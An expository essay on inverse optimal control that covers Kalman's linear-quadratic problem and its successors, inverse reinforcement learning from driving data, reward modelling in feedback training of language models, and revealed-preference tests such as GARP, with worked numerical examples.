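# What classical inverse optimal control assumed, and which assumptions fail for learned agents

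## What does it take to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring which objective an agent's behaviour would maximise. Rudolf Kalman posed it in 1964. Economists later took it up as structural estimation, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated it as a machine-learning problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Developers now use the same inference as part of training language models. They collect people's judgements of a model's answers, infer from them what those people value, and train the model to provide it.

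A driver's choice of lane is a small example of behaviour from which we can try to infer an objective. On the ExpressLanes of Los Angeles, drivers can pay a toll that varies with traffic to leave a congested freeway for a faster lane alongside. *The Value of Urgency* (Bento, Roth and Waxman, 2020) studied the records of drivers who paid. In the morning peak, they paid an average of $3.73 and saved an average of 4.30 minutes. If they paid only to save time, they value an hour at about $52. The average wage in the city is $20 an hour, and by the US government's usual rule of thumb an hour of travel time would be worth at most $10.

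Bento and colleagues fitted a different objective. In their model, drivers pay for the minutes saved, for a more predictable journey, and a fixed amount per trip regardless of the minutes saved. They interpreted the fixed amount as what drivers pay to avoid being late, and estimated it at $3.24, or 87% of what drivers were willing to pay. They valued time itself at $8.19 an hour. Both models fit the same average toll, but they give different predictions when the time saved changes. If the lane saved 8.6 minutes instead of 4.3, a driver who paid only for time, at $52 an hour, would pay up to $7.46. Under Bento and colleagues' model, the driver would pay up to about $4.41, leaving predictability aside. The analyst determined much of that difference in advance by choosing what form the objective could take.

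### The forward and the inverse problem

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a model of choice over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses it as common ground between economics and machine learning. A state describes the situation, such as where the driver is, the time, the traffic and when the meeting starts. An action is something the driver can do in that state, such as entering the toll lane. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward r(s, a) scores taking action a in state s. With the sign reversed it is a cost, which is a natural way to write a toll. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward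 now. Route models often set γ to 1 because trips are short.

The forward problem goes from objective to behaviour. Given the dynamics, the discount factor and the reward, find the policy that maximises the expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Dynamic programming solves this by way of the value V(s), the best expected total that any policy can reach from state s. The best action in each state is then the one with the highest

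Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows. For the toll driver the calculation is short. At $8.19 an hour, 4.3 minutes are worth 59 cents, so a driver who cares only about time keeps the $3.73 and sits in traffic. Add $3.24 for arriving on time and the lane is worth $3.83. The driver pays.

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the states, the actions and the dynamics, and has a record of what someone did, but doesn't know the reward. The driver paid $3.73, but any urgency above $3.14 would have led to the same payment, so one choice only sets a bound on the objective. Even a complete policy is generally optimal for many different rewards.

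The forward problem nearly always has a single best action in each state, but real drivers in what looks like the same state do different things. If drivers were perfect optimisers, such data would have a probability of zero, so inverse methods add a model of error. The most common one is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ). A modelled driver almost always takes the best action when σ is close to zero and chooses almost at random when σ is large.

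### Five assumptions

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred a reward function from the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each stretch of road by its features (road type, speed, number of lanes, kind of turn), gave each feature a weight, and took the reward of a route to be the weighted sum. To fit the weights, they repeatedly compared the model's predictions with the routes the taxis took and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. If the taxis covered more interstate miles than the model predicted, for example, they raised the weight on interstates. On trips held back from the fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the taxi took, against 72% for a rule that always predicts the fastest route.

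That result rests on five assumptions, which run through the classical literature in one form or another:

- Analyst and chooser both know the dynamics. The Pittsburgh model contained the road network, and taxi drivers know their city. Ramachandran and Amir, who treated the problem in Bayesian terms, likewise put the dynamics among the givens. In Los Angeles this was open to doubt, since drivers might misjudge the minutes they were buying. Partway through the period of the study, signs went up at the lane entrances showing the predicted saving. The estimated urgency rose, which counts against the idea that it was a mistake about minutes.
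- The cost has a known form, so that only some numbers in it are missing. Ziebart and colleagues had 22 feature counts to weight. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper that also took driving as its example, has the same weighted sum of known features.
- The chooser takes the best option, or errs in a way that the analyst can write down. In the taxi model, better routes are exponentially more likely. A driver who keeps to one road out of habit errs in some other way.
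- There is one chooser with one stable objective. The taxi study fitted a single set of weights to 25 people, at all hours and for all destinations.
- Observation leaves the choice unaffected. A taxi driver with a GPS logger probably drives as usual. A commuter who expects next year's tolls to depend on this year's payments has a reason to stay out of the lane.

When one of these fails, the error tends to end up in the inferred objective. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who bypasses a tolled road. The traveller may be sensitive to the price, but the cause could also be a deadline for dropping a child at school, the lack of a vehicle, incomplete information about the roads, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion caused by other travellers. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit the behaviour in all six cases, so that a missing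 car or a faulty sensor is mistaken for a preference. To avoid this, the paper proposes separate models of what can physically happen, what the traveller wants, how wants turn into choices, and how choices turn into data.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback infers an objective from a person's judgments of text. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) map the prompt to the state and the response to the action. Developers usually start with a model already trained to imitate good answers, then proceed in three steps.

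They first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The rater may be a person or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model.

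Next they fit a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the numbers to the rater's choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Only differences enter the formula, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The formula is softmax choice between two options, and it assumes that a rater's chance of picking the worse response depends only on how close the two are in value, rising as the gap narrows. It also assumes a single scale of value, although the labels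 come from a population of raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how training pools these labels into a single score.

The last step trains the policy π, which is the language model itself, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and the responses y that the policy writes. The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this step, and it grows as the two part ways. The number β sets the price of departure. One reason to charge it is that the reward model is a proxy, with data behind it only for responses like those the raters compared. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution:

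π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.5, a response that scores one point above another has its odds against that other response multiplied by about 7.4. Nobody can compute this policy directly, because there are too many possible responses, so developers approach it by sampling responses and updating the network.

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) still presents this sequence as the classical pipeline, but the sequence is no longer the only source of reward. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward can also come from a program that verifies the answer or from a language model that scores it against written criteria. Where a program can check the answer, developers don't need to infer anyone's objective. Preference reward models remain attractive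 for open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answer.

### The rater and the trained model

In feedback training, the rater chooses between responses, and inverting those choices produces the reward model. The language model also chooses, since it writes one response out of all those it could have written. It is a learned agent because its policy came from training and nobody computed it from a stated objective. An observer can ask which objective the model's behaviour would maximise, as Ziebart and colleagues asked about taxi drivers.

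The objective inferred from a trained policy's behaviour may differ from the reward model used to train it. If training had reached the exact solution above, the policy would be optimal for the KL-penalised objective, and an observer who knew β and the reference policy could calculate differences in reward from the model's own probabilities. (Direct preference optimisation uses that identity to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.) But training only approximates the solution, and it does so on a particular set of prompts. Suppose that raters prefer polite emails to professors, and that the polite drafts also happen to be longer. A model trained on those choices might write long emails, polite or not. The raters' choices and the model's emails would then imply different objectives, and each objective could correctly describe the behaviour it was inferred from.

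### Why copying the behaviour is not enough

Copying behaviour is easier than inferring its objective. Supervised learning can fit a policy to pairs of states and actions without assuming that anyone was optimising, and that may be enough for next week's traffic on the same roads. Ng and Russell had new situations in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes.

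In route planning, for example, a policy for driving to the station doesn't help with driving to the airport, but a reward for each stretch of road works for any destination, because a planner can search for the best-scoring route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a system that works this way on a network with about 200 million states. Worldwide, its suggested driving route exactly matched the traveller's 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for routes chosen to minimise a hand-designed sum of travel time and penalties.

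Economists infer people's objectives to predict how they would respond to policies that have no precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so there was hardly any behaviour under a low tax to copy. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and co-authors inferred car buyers' preferences from the high-tax years and then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They calculated that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

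The Danish result is a calculation about a reform that is not in the data, and the Google result is about predicting trips, with no new toll or closure to test it. Tran and colleagues reviewed the transport literature and found little evidence on how well inferred rewards predict responses to actual interventions. They argue that a reward transfers only if it has captured a stable preference rather than a peculiarity of one city's roads, congestion or sensors.

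Feedback training meets this condition quickly, because the policy soon writes responses that no rater has seen and the reward model has to score them. For someone studying a finished model, the new circumstances are the situations that no test covered. An inferred objective can be used to predict what the model will do in those situations, which a record of past outputs can't do alone. The prediction is useful if the same objective still governs the model's behaviour there.

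## What did control theorists assume when they recovered a cost from a controller?

Control theorists first solved the inverse problem for machines whose equations and exact control rule they knew, so they had nothing to estimate. In *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, Kalaba and Bellman (1963) asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints. A year later, Kalman narrowed the question in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He asked whether a linear feedback that keeps a linear system stable is optimal for some quadratic cost.

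*On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) describes how engineers of the time often picked a cost by trial and error, changing its weights until the resulting controller looked good. Kalman hoped to find "general properties shared by all optimal control laws", not to learn what anyone wanted. An engineer could use these properties to check whether a given controller was optimal in any sense.

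### The linear-quadratic regulator

Picture a chemical reactor that heats itself, so that the further its temperature is above the set point, the faster it rises. Let x be the deviation from the set point and u the heating that a controller applies, with negative values for cooling. The dynamics are

dx/dt = ax + bu,

where a is the rate at which a deviation grows by itself and b is the effect of one unit of control. The cost is the integral over all future time of

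qx² + ru².

The weight q penalises error and r penalises control effort. Engineers call the controller that minimises this cost the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

Let V(x) be the lowest cost that any controller can achieve from deviation x, and try the form V(x) = px². Under the best controller, the cost incurred at each moment exactly offsets the fall in V, and no other control does better:

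0 = min over u of [qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + bu)].

The bracket is quadratic in u. Setting its derivative to zero gives u = −(bp/r)x, which is a linear feedback u = −kx with gain k = bp/r. After substitution every term contains x², which cancels and leaves

q + 2ap − b²p²/r = 0.

This is the Riccati equation for a single state. Its positive solution p fixes the best control at every temperature at once. The cancellation depends on linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Without them an engineer generally has to compute V numerically, state by state. With several states and controls, the same argument gives a matrix equation,

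AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP,

where the matrices A and B describe the dynamics, Q and R hold the weights, and K holds the gains.

Going backwards is easier than going forwards. An analyst who knows k can write p = rk/b, put that into the Riccati equation and read off

q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

Only the ratio comes out. Doubling both weights doubles the cost of every controller and leaves the best one where it was.

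### Gains that the standard cost can't explain

With a = b = 1, the reactor runs away without control, and any gain above 1 stabilises it. The table shows three such gains, with the squared error and squared effort that accumulate under each when the reactor starts one degree too hot.

| Gain k | Total squared error | Total squared effort | Implied q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
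| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

A gain of 3 is optimal if error is weighted three times as heavily as effort. A gain of 2 is optimal if error has zero weight and the controller only has to stabilise the reactor with as little effort as possible. A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the reactor, but it would be optimal only with a negative weight on error, which would reward the controller for being off target. As the table shows, a gain of 2 produces less error with less effort than a gain of 1.5, so it is the better choice under any non-negative weights.

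So Kalman's question has a real answer, and some stabilising controllers fail. He stated the condition in terms of frequencies, which is how engineers of the time judged feedback. Suppose an engineer cuts the loop and feeds in a signal that oscillates at frequency ω. The system and the controller return it multiplied by −L(iω), where L(iω) = kb/(iω − a) for the reactor. The difference between the signal sent and the signal returned is 1 + L(iω) times the original, and engineers call this factor the return difference. For a system with one control, Kalman's condition is

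|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency.

For the reactor, a few lines of algebra turn the left side into something familiar:

|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + (q/r) b²/(ω² + a²).

The return difference is therefore at least 1 exactly when the implied weight on error is non-negative. Feedback divides the effect of variations in the system's components by the return difference, so under this condition it does not increase that effect. Compared with a controller that issues the same commands without feedback, a gain of 3 halves the effect of slow variations and a gain of 1.5 doubles it. Obermayer and Muckler summarize Kalman's result as saying that a control law is optimal if and only if feedback reduces the effect of component variations.

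This result appeals to engineers because a property that good designers already wanted distinguishes optimal controllers from others. It assumes that the system is linear with constant coefficients, that the controller responds to every state variable, and that the cost is a sum of squares with no term that mixes state and control. According to *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018), Anderson later extended the frequency condition to systems with several controls. The restriction on the cost turned out to matter more than the number of controls.

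### What happens when the cost may take other forms

Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, added a cross term, the product of state and control, to the quadratic cost. They proved that every linear system with feedback from its current state is optimal for some cost of this form.

For the reactor with gain 1.5, one such cost is 1.25x² + 2xu + u². Rearranged, it is

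0.25x² + (x + u)².

Since x + u is the rate at which the temperature changes, this cost penalizes both error and rapid change. It is never negative, and an engineer worried about cracking the vessel might choose it deliberately. The gain of 1.5 looked irrational only because the earlier cost had no term for rapid change.

A shorter proof of the theorem shows how little it requires. For any feedback u = −kx, the cost (u + kx)² is zero when the controller follows the feedback and positive when it doesn't. So the feedback is optimal for that cost whatever k is, even if it lets the reactor explode. Such a cost only describes the controller, and inferring it gives no information about what the controller is for.

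The cross term also weakens the inference for controllers that passed Kalman's test. With gain 3, the cost 3x² + u² is no longer the only candidate, because 5x² + 2xu + u² gives the same gain. An analyst who allows cross terms therefore can't recover the relative weight of error and effort. Kreindler and Jameson also allowed costs on the derivatives of the control. Every sufficiently smooth linear controller is then optimal for some cost, including those with internal memory and those that respond to outside signals in advance.

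The gain of 1.5 can be optimal without cross terms if the cost uses higher even powers instead of squares. Brockett (1977) made this substitution in a paper on linear systems with polynomial costs. On a plot of L(iω) in the complex plane, Kalman's condition for quadratic costs requires the curve to stay outside a circle whose diameter runs from −2 to 0. For fourth-degree costs the diameter runs only from −4/3 to 0, and as the degree rises the circle shrinks towards the one from −1 to 0. The curve for gain 1.5 starts at −1.5, which is inside the circle for quadratic costs but outside the one for fourth-degree costs. The cost 1.6875x⁴ + u⁴, which puts a positive weight on error, makes this gain optimal.

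For higher degrees, staying outside the circle is necessary but no longer sufficient. Some controllers also fail the test. In Brockett's example, a force pushes a mass, and the damping ratio measures how quickly oscillations die out. A feedback can be optimal for a quadratic cost only if its damping ratio is at least about 0.71. With polynomial costs of increasingly high degree, this minimum falls to 0.5. The result of Kalman's test therefore depends on both the controller and the family of costs. If a controller fails, either it is suboptimal or its cost lies outside the family, and the analyst can't tell which from the controller's behaviour.

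### Two costs, one controller

Even within quadratic costs that have no cross term between state and control, a system with more than one state raises a further difficulty. Consider a cart with position y and velocity v, pushed by a force u, and the feedback u = −y − 2v. That feedback is optimal for the cost

y² + 2v² + u²

and also for the cost

y² − 2yv + 2v² + u².

The extra term can't affect which controller is best, although it looks like a preference about the combination of position and velocity. Because 2yv is the rate at which y² changes, the term's integral depends only on where the cart starts and ends. The term therefore adds the same amount, y(0)², for every controller that brings the cart to rest at zero.

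In *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory* (1974), John Casti used two facts about an optimal feedback that hold even when the dynamics are nonlinear. The running cost equals the rate at which the lowest achievable future cost falls, and at each state no small change in the control would lower the total cost. Because the feedback is known, Casti could combine these facts to eliminate the unknown future cost, which left a differential equation that any cost must satisfy if the feedback is optimal for it. In *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (1980), he gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to produce the same optimal feedback under fixed dynamics, and recovered the earlier linear-quadratic results as a special case.

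In that special case, with the weight on control fixed, Casti's memorandum shows that the state weights Q are unique only when there are as many controls as states and the matrix B is invertible. This is because the gains determine only BᵀP, not all of P. In the cart, which has two states and one control, the gains determine two of the three independent numbers in P. The third can take any value that keeps the cost non-negative. The one-state reactor met Casti's condition, so its answer was unique.

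### A human at the controls

Obermayer and Muckler made one of the first attempts to apply Kalman's method to people, in a report for NASA. They reasoned that if people were optimising, the method would reveal what they were optimising for. In the experiments they drew on, a person watched a displayed error and moved a control to cancel it. Earlier investigators had fitted linear models to people's responses, with a gain, one or more lags and a reaction delay.

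To obtain a single answer they had to assume a good deal. They dropped the reaction delay, on the grounds that it was inadvertent and no part of the attempt to track well. They set the price of control to 1, gave no weight to the final state and ruled out products of different state variables, which left one unknown weight for each state. In the simplest case, they treated the person's own lag as the system under control, with a as its rate of decay, and the weight on error came out as

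Q = K(K + 2a).

This is the reactor's formula for a system that settles by itself. It is positive for any positive gain, so in this case the method couldn't have shown that a person was failing to optimise. The weights ranged from about 7 to about 507 across the tracking conditions, which is hard to reconcile with one stable objective.

In more complicated tasks, some weights were negative. Obermayer and Muckler analysed eight fitted models from a study by Adams, and the weight on the third state variable was negative in all eight. They noticed that negative weights appeared where the fitted model had no feedback from one or more state variables, usually a higher derivative of the error that was hard to measure. They didn't take the negative weights literally, as a sign that the operators wanted more of that error.

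The cart shows how this happens. With a weight of 1 on control and no products of state variables in the cost, the implied weight on velocity is k₂² − 2k₁, where k₁ is the gain on position and k₂ the gain on velocity. The true gains of 1 and 2 imply a weight of 2. If the fitted model captures only half of the response to velocity, the implied weight is −1, and the recovered cost rewards speed only because the model omits part of the response. When Obermayer and Muckler added a moderate response to the missing variable in one of their own cases, the weights became positive.

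They also suggested that the operators might have been minimising the absolute error rather than its square, or estimating the missing variables from the ones they could see. Different operators might also have had different aims, since experimenters had told them only vaguely to keep the error small. Without better instructions, they warned, researchers would be collecting data from "various different subjects doing various different tasks at their own whimsy". The study had too few subjects to decide between these explanations.

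### From exact gains to recorded trajectories

Kalman, Casti and the others started from an exact feedback law. A recording contains only states and controls, usually with noise, so the analyst has to estimate the law, and any error in the estimate carries over into the inferred cost. In the reactor, if the analyst measures a true gain of 3 as 2.9, the inferred weight is 2.61 instead of 3. A controller with a true weight of 0.1 on error has a gain of about 2.05. If the analyst measures 1.95, the inferred weight is about −0.1, and the controller fails Kalman's test because of measurement noise alone, even though it is exactly optimal.

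Analysts therefore moved from asking whether an exact cost exists to asking which cost fits best. Li and colleagues describe two approaches. One adjusts the weights round by round, as in the taxi study, and is slow because it solves the forward problem again in every round. The other avoids this by writing down the conditions that any optimal trajectory satisfies and choosing the weights for which the recorded trajectory violates them least.

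Li and colleagues studied controllers that act over a fixed period, with a gain that changes over time. An older result by Jameson and Kreindler could recover costs in this setting, but the weights might change over time or be negative. Li and colleagues gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a cost with constant, non-negative weights to exist. Where the condition fails, their method finds the cost whose optimal controller is closest to the one observed. The method therefore returns a cost even if the agent wasn't optimising anything. The only sign of this is the size of the remaining mismatch, and the analyst has to decide how much is too much.

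### When the cost matrices can be recovered

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the conditions for recovery much more exact. In *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the analyst knows the dynamics and the gain K(t) throughout a fixed period. They study whether the analyst can recover the control weights R, which earlier work had usually taken as given. If the state weights and the final weights are known, R is unique if and only if the rows of K(t), each of which gives the response of one control, are linearly independent over the period. For example, if a vehicle has two thrusters that always push equally, a penalty on the difference between them is always zero, so no observation of the vehicle could show whether the cost includes that penalty.

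Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, drop the assumption that the analyst knows the dynamics. Observing the reactor at a single constant gain is not enough to determine them. At a gain of 3, the temperature deviation shrinks at rate 2, which gives one equation, a − 3b = −2. Both a = 1, b = 1 and a = 4, b = 2 satisfy it.

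A deadline can supply the missing equation. Suppose the run ends at a fixed time, with q = 3, r = 1 and an added penalty of 1 times the square of the final deviation. The optimal gain is close to 3 well before the deadline and falls to 1 at the end, because a deviation adds less to the total cost when little time remains, and so justifies less effort. At the end the deviation has stopped shrinking, so a − b = 0. Combining this with the earlier equation gives a = 1 and b = 1, and the cost follows. If the weight on the final penalty had been 3, the gain would have stayed at 3 throughout, and a and b could not have been determined separately from the data.

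Yu and colleagues turn this idea into three computable numbers, which measure how varied the observed states are, how much the gain varies, and how strongly a change in the weights would violate optimality. When the starting states cover every direction and the other two numbers are positive, the dynamics and the weights are unique once the analyst fixes the overall scale. The theorem requires the final weights to be a known multiple of the running state weights, a multiple that someone studying a person or an animal would rarely know. Yu and colleagues also prove that their estimates converge on the true values as noisy data accumulate. However, the error bounds worsen rapidly as any of the three numbers approaches zero, so the estimates can be too inaccurate to use even when the weights are unique.

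Many real controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first, measure the new state and plan again, which engineers call receding-horizon control. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) assume that the analyst knows the dynamics and the number of steps planned, but sees only the first action of each plan.

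With a quadratic cost that may also include linear terms, the first action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. For one state variable and one control, this is a straight line, and its slope and intercept aren't enough to recover a cost with three unknown coefficients. In general, with n state variables and m controls, at most m(n + 1) coefficients are recoverable, or mn if there are no linear terms. In the one-variable case, once the analyst has seen the actions at two different states, further observations add no information. In higher dimensions, the same holds for any new state in the affine hull of the old ones, which is the smallest flat surface (line, plane and so on) that contains them.

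If the controller and its conditions stay the same, any cost that reproduces the observed actions predicts the right action everywhere in that hull, even if it isn't the true cost. Outside the hull, the prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. If only the linear terms are unknown, one exact observation is enough to predict the action at every state, although an analyst can never recover all of those terms together.

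It matters when the conditions change. Jin and colleagues simulated a system like the cart, with a controller that planned ten steps ahead, and gave three methods eight observations from a single run. They then used each method to predict the controller's actions at 1,000 new states if it planned only four or two steps ahead. The table gives the mean error in the predicted action when the observations were exact.

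| Method | Four steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the gains directly and reuse them | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| Infer a cost, treating the run as one long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Infer a cost, allowing for replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The inferred costs transferred better than the copied gains, because a new planning horizon changes the gains but not the cost. Even the best method made errors on exact data, because the state weights contained three unknown numbers and the gains of a controller with two states and one control can determine at most two. When Jin and colleagues added 5% noise to the recorded actions, the advantage of modelling the replanning shrank, and at two steps it vanished (0.35 against 0.34). The simulation also favoured inference because the controller minimised a quadratic cost and the analyst knew its dynamics and control weight.

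### What each result assumes

All of these results treat the controller as an exact optimiser of its cost. They allow noise only in the recorded data. Yu and colleagues put it in the measurements, and Jin and colleagues put it in the recorded actions. The theory doesn't cover an agent that sometimes chooses badly, like the softmax chooser, one whose cost changes over time, or one that behaves differently because someone is watching. The other assumptions vary between results.

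| Result | What the analyst has | Costs allowed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | Linear dynamics, one control, exact constant gains | Quadratic, no state–control cross term | A test of whether a cost exists |
| Kreindler and Jameson | Linear dynamics, exact linear feedback | Quadratic with a cross term | A cost always exists |
| Brockett | Linear dynamics, one control, exact gains | Polynomials of even degree | A weaker test |
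| Casti | Known dynamics, linear or not, and the exact feedback law | Smooth running costs | Conditions for two costs to share a feedback law |
| Obermayer and Muckler | A linear model of a person, without reaction delay | Weighted squares only | One weight per state variable, sometimes negative |
| Li and colleagues | Known linear dynamics, gains over a fixed period | Quadratic, control weights given | An existence test, or the nearest cost |
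| Cao and colleagues | Known linear dynamics, exact gains over a fixed period | Quadratic, constant weights | When the control weights are unique |
| Yu and colleagues | Noisy states and controls, linear dynamics of unknown value | Quadratic, final weights a known multiple of the state weights | When dynamics and cost are both unique, up to scale |
| Jin and colleagues | Known linear dynamics and planning horizon, first actions only | Quadratic plus linear terms | When the cost is unique, and where prediction is exact without it |

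## What did economists assume when they recovered preferences from choices?

Kalman's test depended on which costs an engineer was willing to consider. Economists found a test of optimisation that avoids this problem by covering every objective under which more is better. It needs a record of what a person bought and at what prices.

In 1938, Paul Samuelson laid the basis for recovering preferences from choices. Nobody could measure utility, so he wanted a theory of demand that started from purchases. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first, which a later purchase can contradict.

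Suppose meat costs 2 a kilo and vegetables cost 1, and a shopper spends 5 on 2 kilos of meat and 1 of vegetables. She could have bought 1 kilo of meat and 2 of vegetables for 4 and spent the rest on more of either, so she must prefer the basket with more meat. The next month the prices have swapped, and she spends 5 on 1 kilo of meat and 2 of vegetables, although the basket with more meat would now have cost 4. By the same reasoning, she must prefer the basket with more vegetables. No stable preference that favors more over less can explain both purchases.

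### A test that needs no formula

Contradictions can also run through several purchases. The table shows three days on which a shopper had 3 to spend and bought one item.

| Day | Fish | Chicken | Beef | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 2 | 4 | Fish |
| Tuesday | 4 | 3 | 2 | Chicken |
| Wednesday | 2 | 4 | 3 | Beef |

No two days contradict each other. But together the purchases rank fish above chicken, chicken above beef, and beef above fish.

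The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out every such cycle. Let xᵢ be the basket the shopper buys at prices pᵢ. She directly reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if xⱼ would have cost no more at those prices (pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ), and a strict preference if it would have cost less. GARP requires that if she reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ, either directly or through a chain of direct preferences, she never directly reveals a strict preference for xⱼ over xᵢ.

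Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian gave it its usual form in 1982. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, set out the version in which three statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best that the shopper could afford.
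- There are numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ > 0, one pair for each purchase, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every pair of purchases.

Uᵢ is the utility of basket i, and λᵢ is the value of a little more money on occasion i. For the shopper with the swapped prices, the inequalities become U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

For example, a shopper might buy 1 kilo of meat and 3 of vegetables when meat costs 2 per kilo and vegetables cost 1, then 3 of meat and 1 of vegetables when the prices are swapped. Each basket costs 5 when the other would have cost 7. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's proof turns these numbers into a utility function by taking the lowest value of Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) over all the purchases. For m kilos of meat and v of vegetables, the utility is the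 smaller of 2m + v and m + 2v, minus 5. Under this function, no basket costing 5 or less had a higher utility than the one the shopper chose, although other functions would fit the choices as well.

The analyst did not have to guess a formula for the shopper's preferences. If the shopper knew the prices, wanted more of each good, cared only about the recorded goods, and kept the same preferences throughout, no formula could explain a violation. But a shopper who optimises may not meet these conditions. For example, a wedding in the first month would explain the extra meat. Because the test needs only budgets and purchases, researchers can apply it to any chooser that can spend a budget, including a language model.

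### Measuring the size of a violation

A single slip in ten years of shopping violates GARP, so economists also measure how serious a violation is. Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index in 1972. The analyst counts a purchase as evidence against another basket only if that basket cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which some utility function fits the remaining evidence. For the shopper with the swapped prices it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 4 when she spent 5. If her utility was the smaller of 2m + v and m + 2v, both her baskets gave her a utility of 4, which she could have reached each time by spending 4 instead of 5, so she wasted a fifth of her money.

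*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three other indices, which give different figures for this shopper. The first measures the largest consistent part of her record, which is one purchase out of two, or 50%. The second measures the profit of a trader who bought each basket when it was cheap and sold it to her when it was expensive. The trader would make 2 on her total spending of 10, or 20%. The third measures the smallest comparison that can be ignored to remove the contradiction, which is worth 1, or 10% of her spending.

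Chen and colleagues used these indices to test whether people's consistency carries over from one setting to another. From the records of 1,055 shoppers at a supermarket chain in southern China, they computed each shopper's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The same people then made 22 decisions in an experiment, each time dividing 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that chance would decide which account paid out. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between consistency in the supermarket and consistency in the experiment, whichever index they used. In a second experiment, 302 shoppers made choices about risk, sharing money and food, and their consistency scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated.

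So evidence that someone optimises in one setting is weak evidence that they do so elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. They also found that supermarket choices were more random, and that consistency there varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Some of this inconsistency may reflect changing preferences rather than poor decision-making. For example, a family that wants stew in winter and salad in summer would score as less consistent on the test.

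### When almost any behaviour passes

Passing the test is informative only if a shopper who wasn't optimising would probably have failed it. At the two sets of prices above, with 5 to spend each month, a shopper contradicts herself only if she spends at least two-thirds of her money on the more expensive good in both months. A shopper who divided her money at random would do that with probability 1/3 in each month and 1/9 in both, so she would pass the test eight times out of nine.

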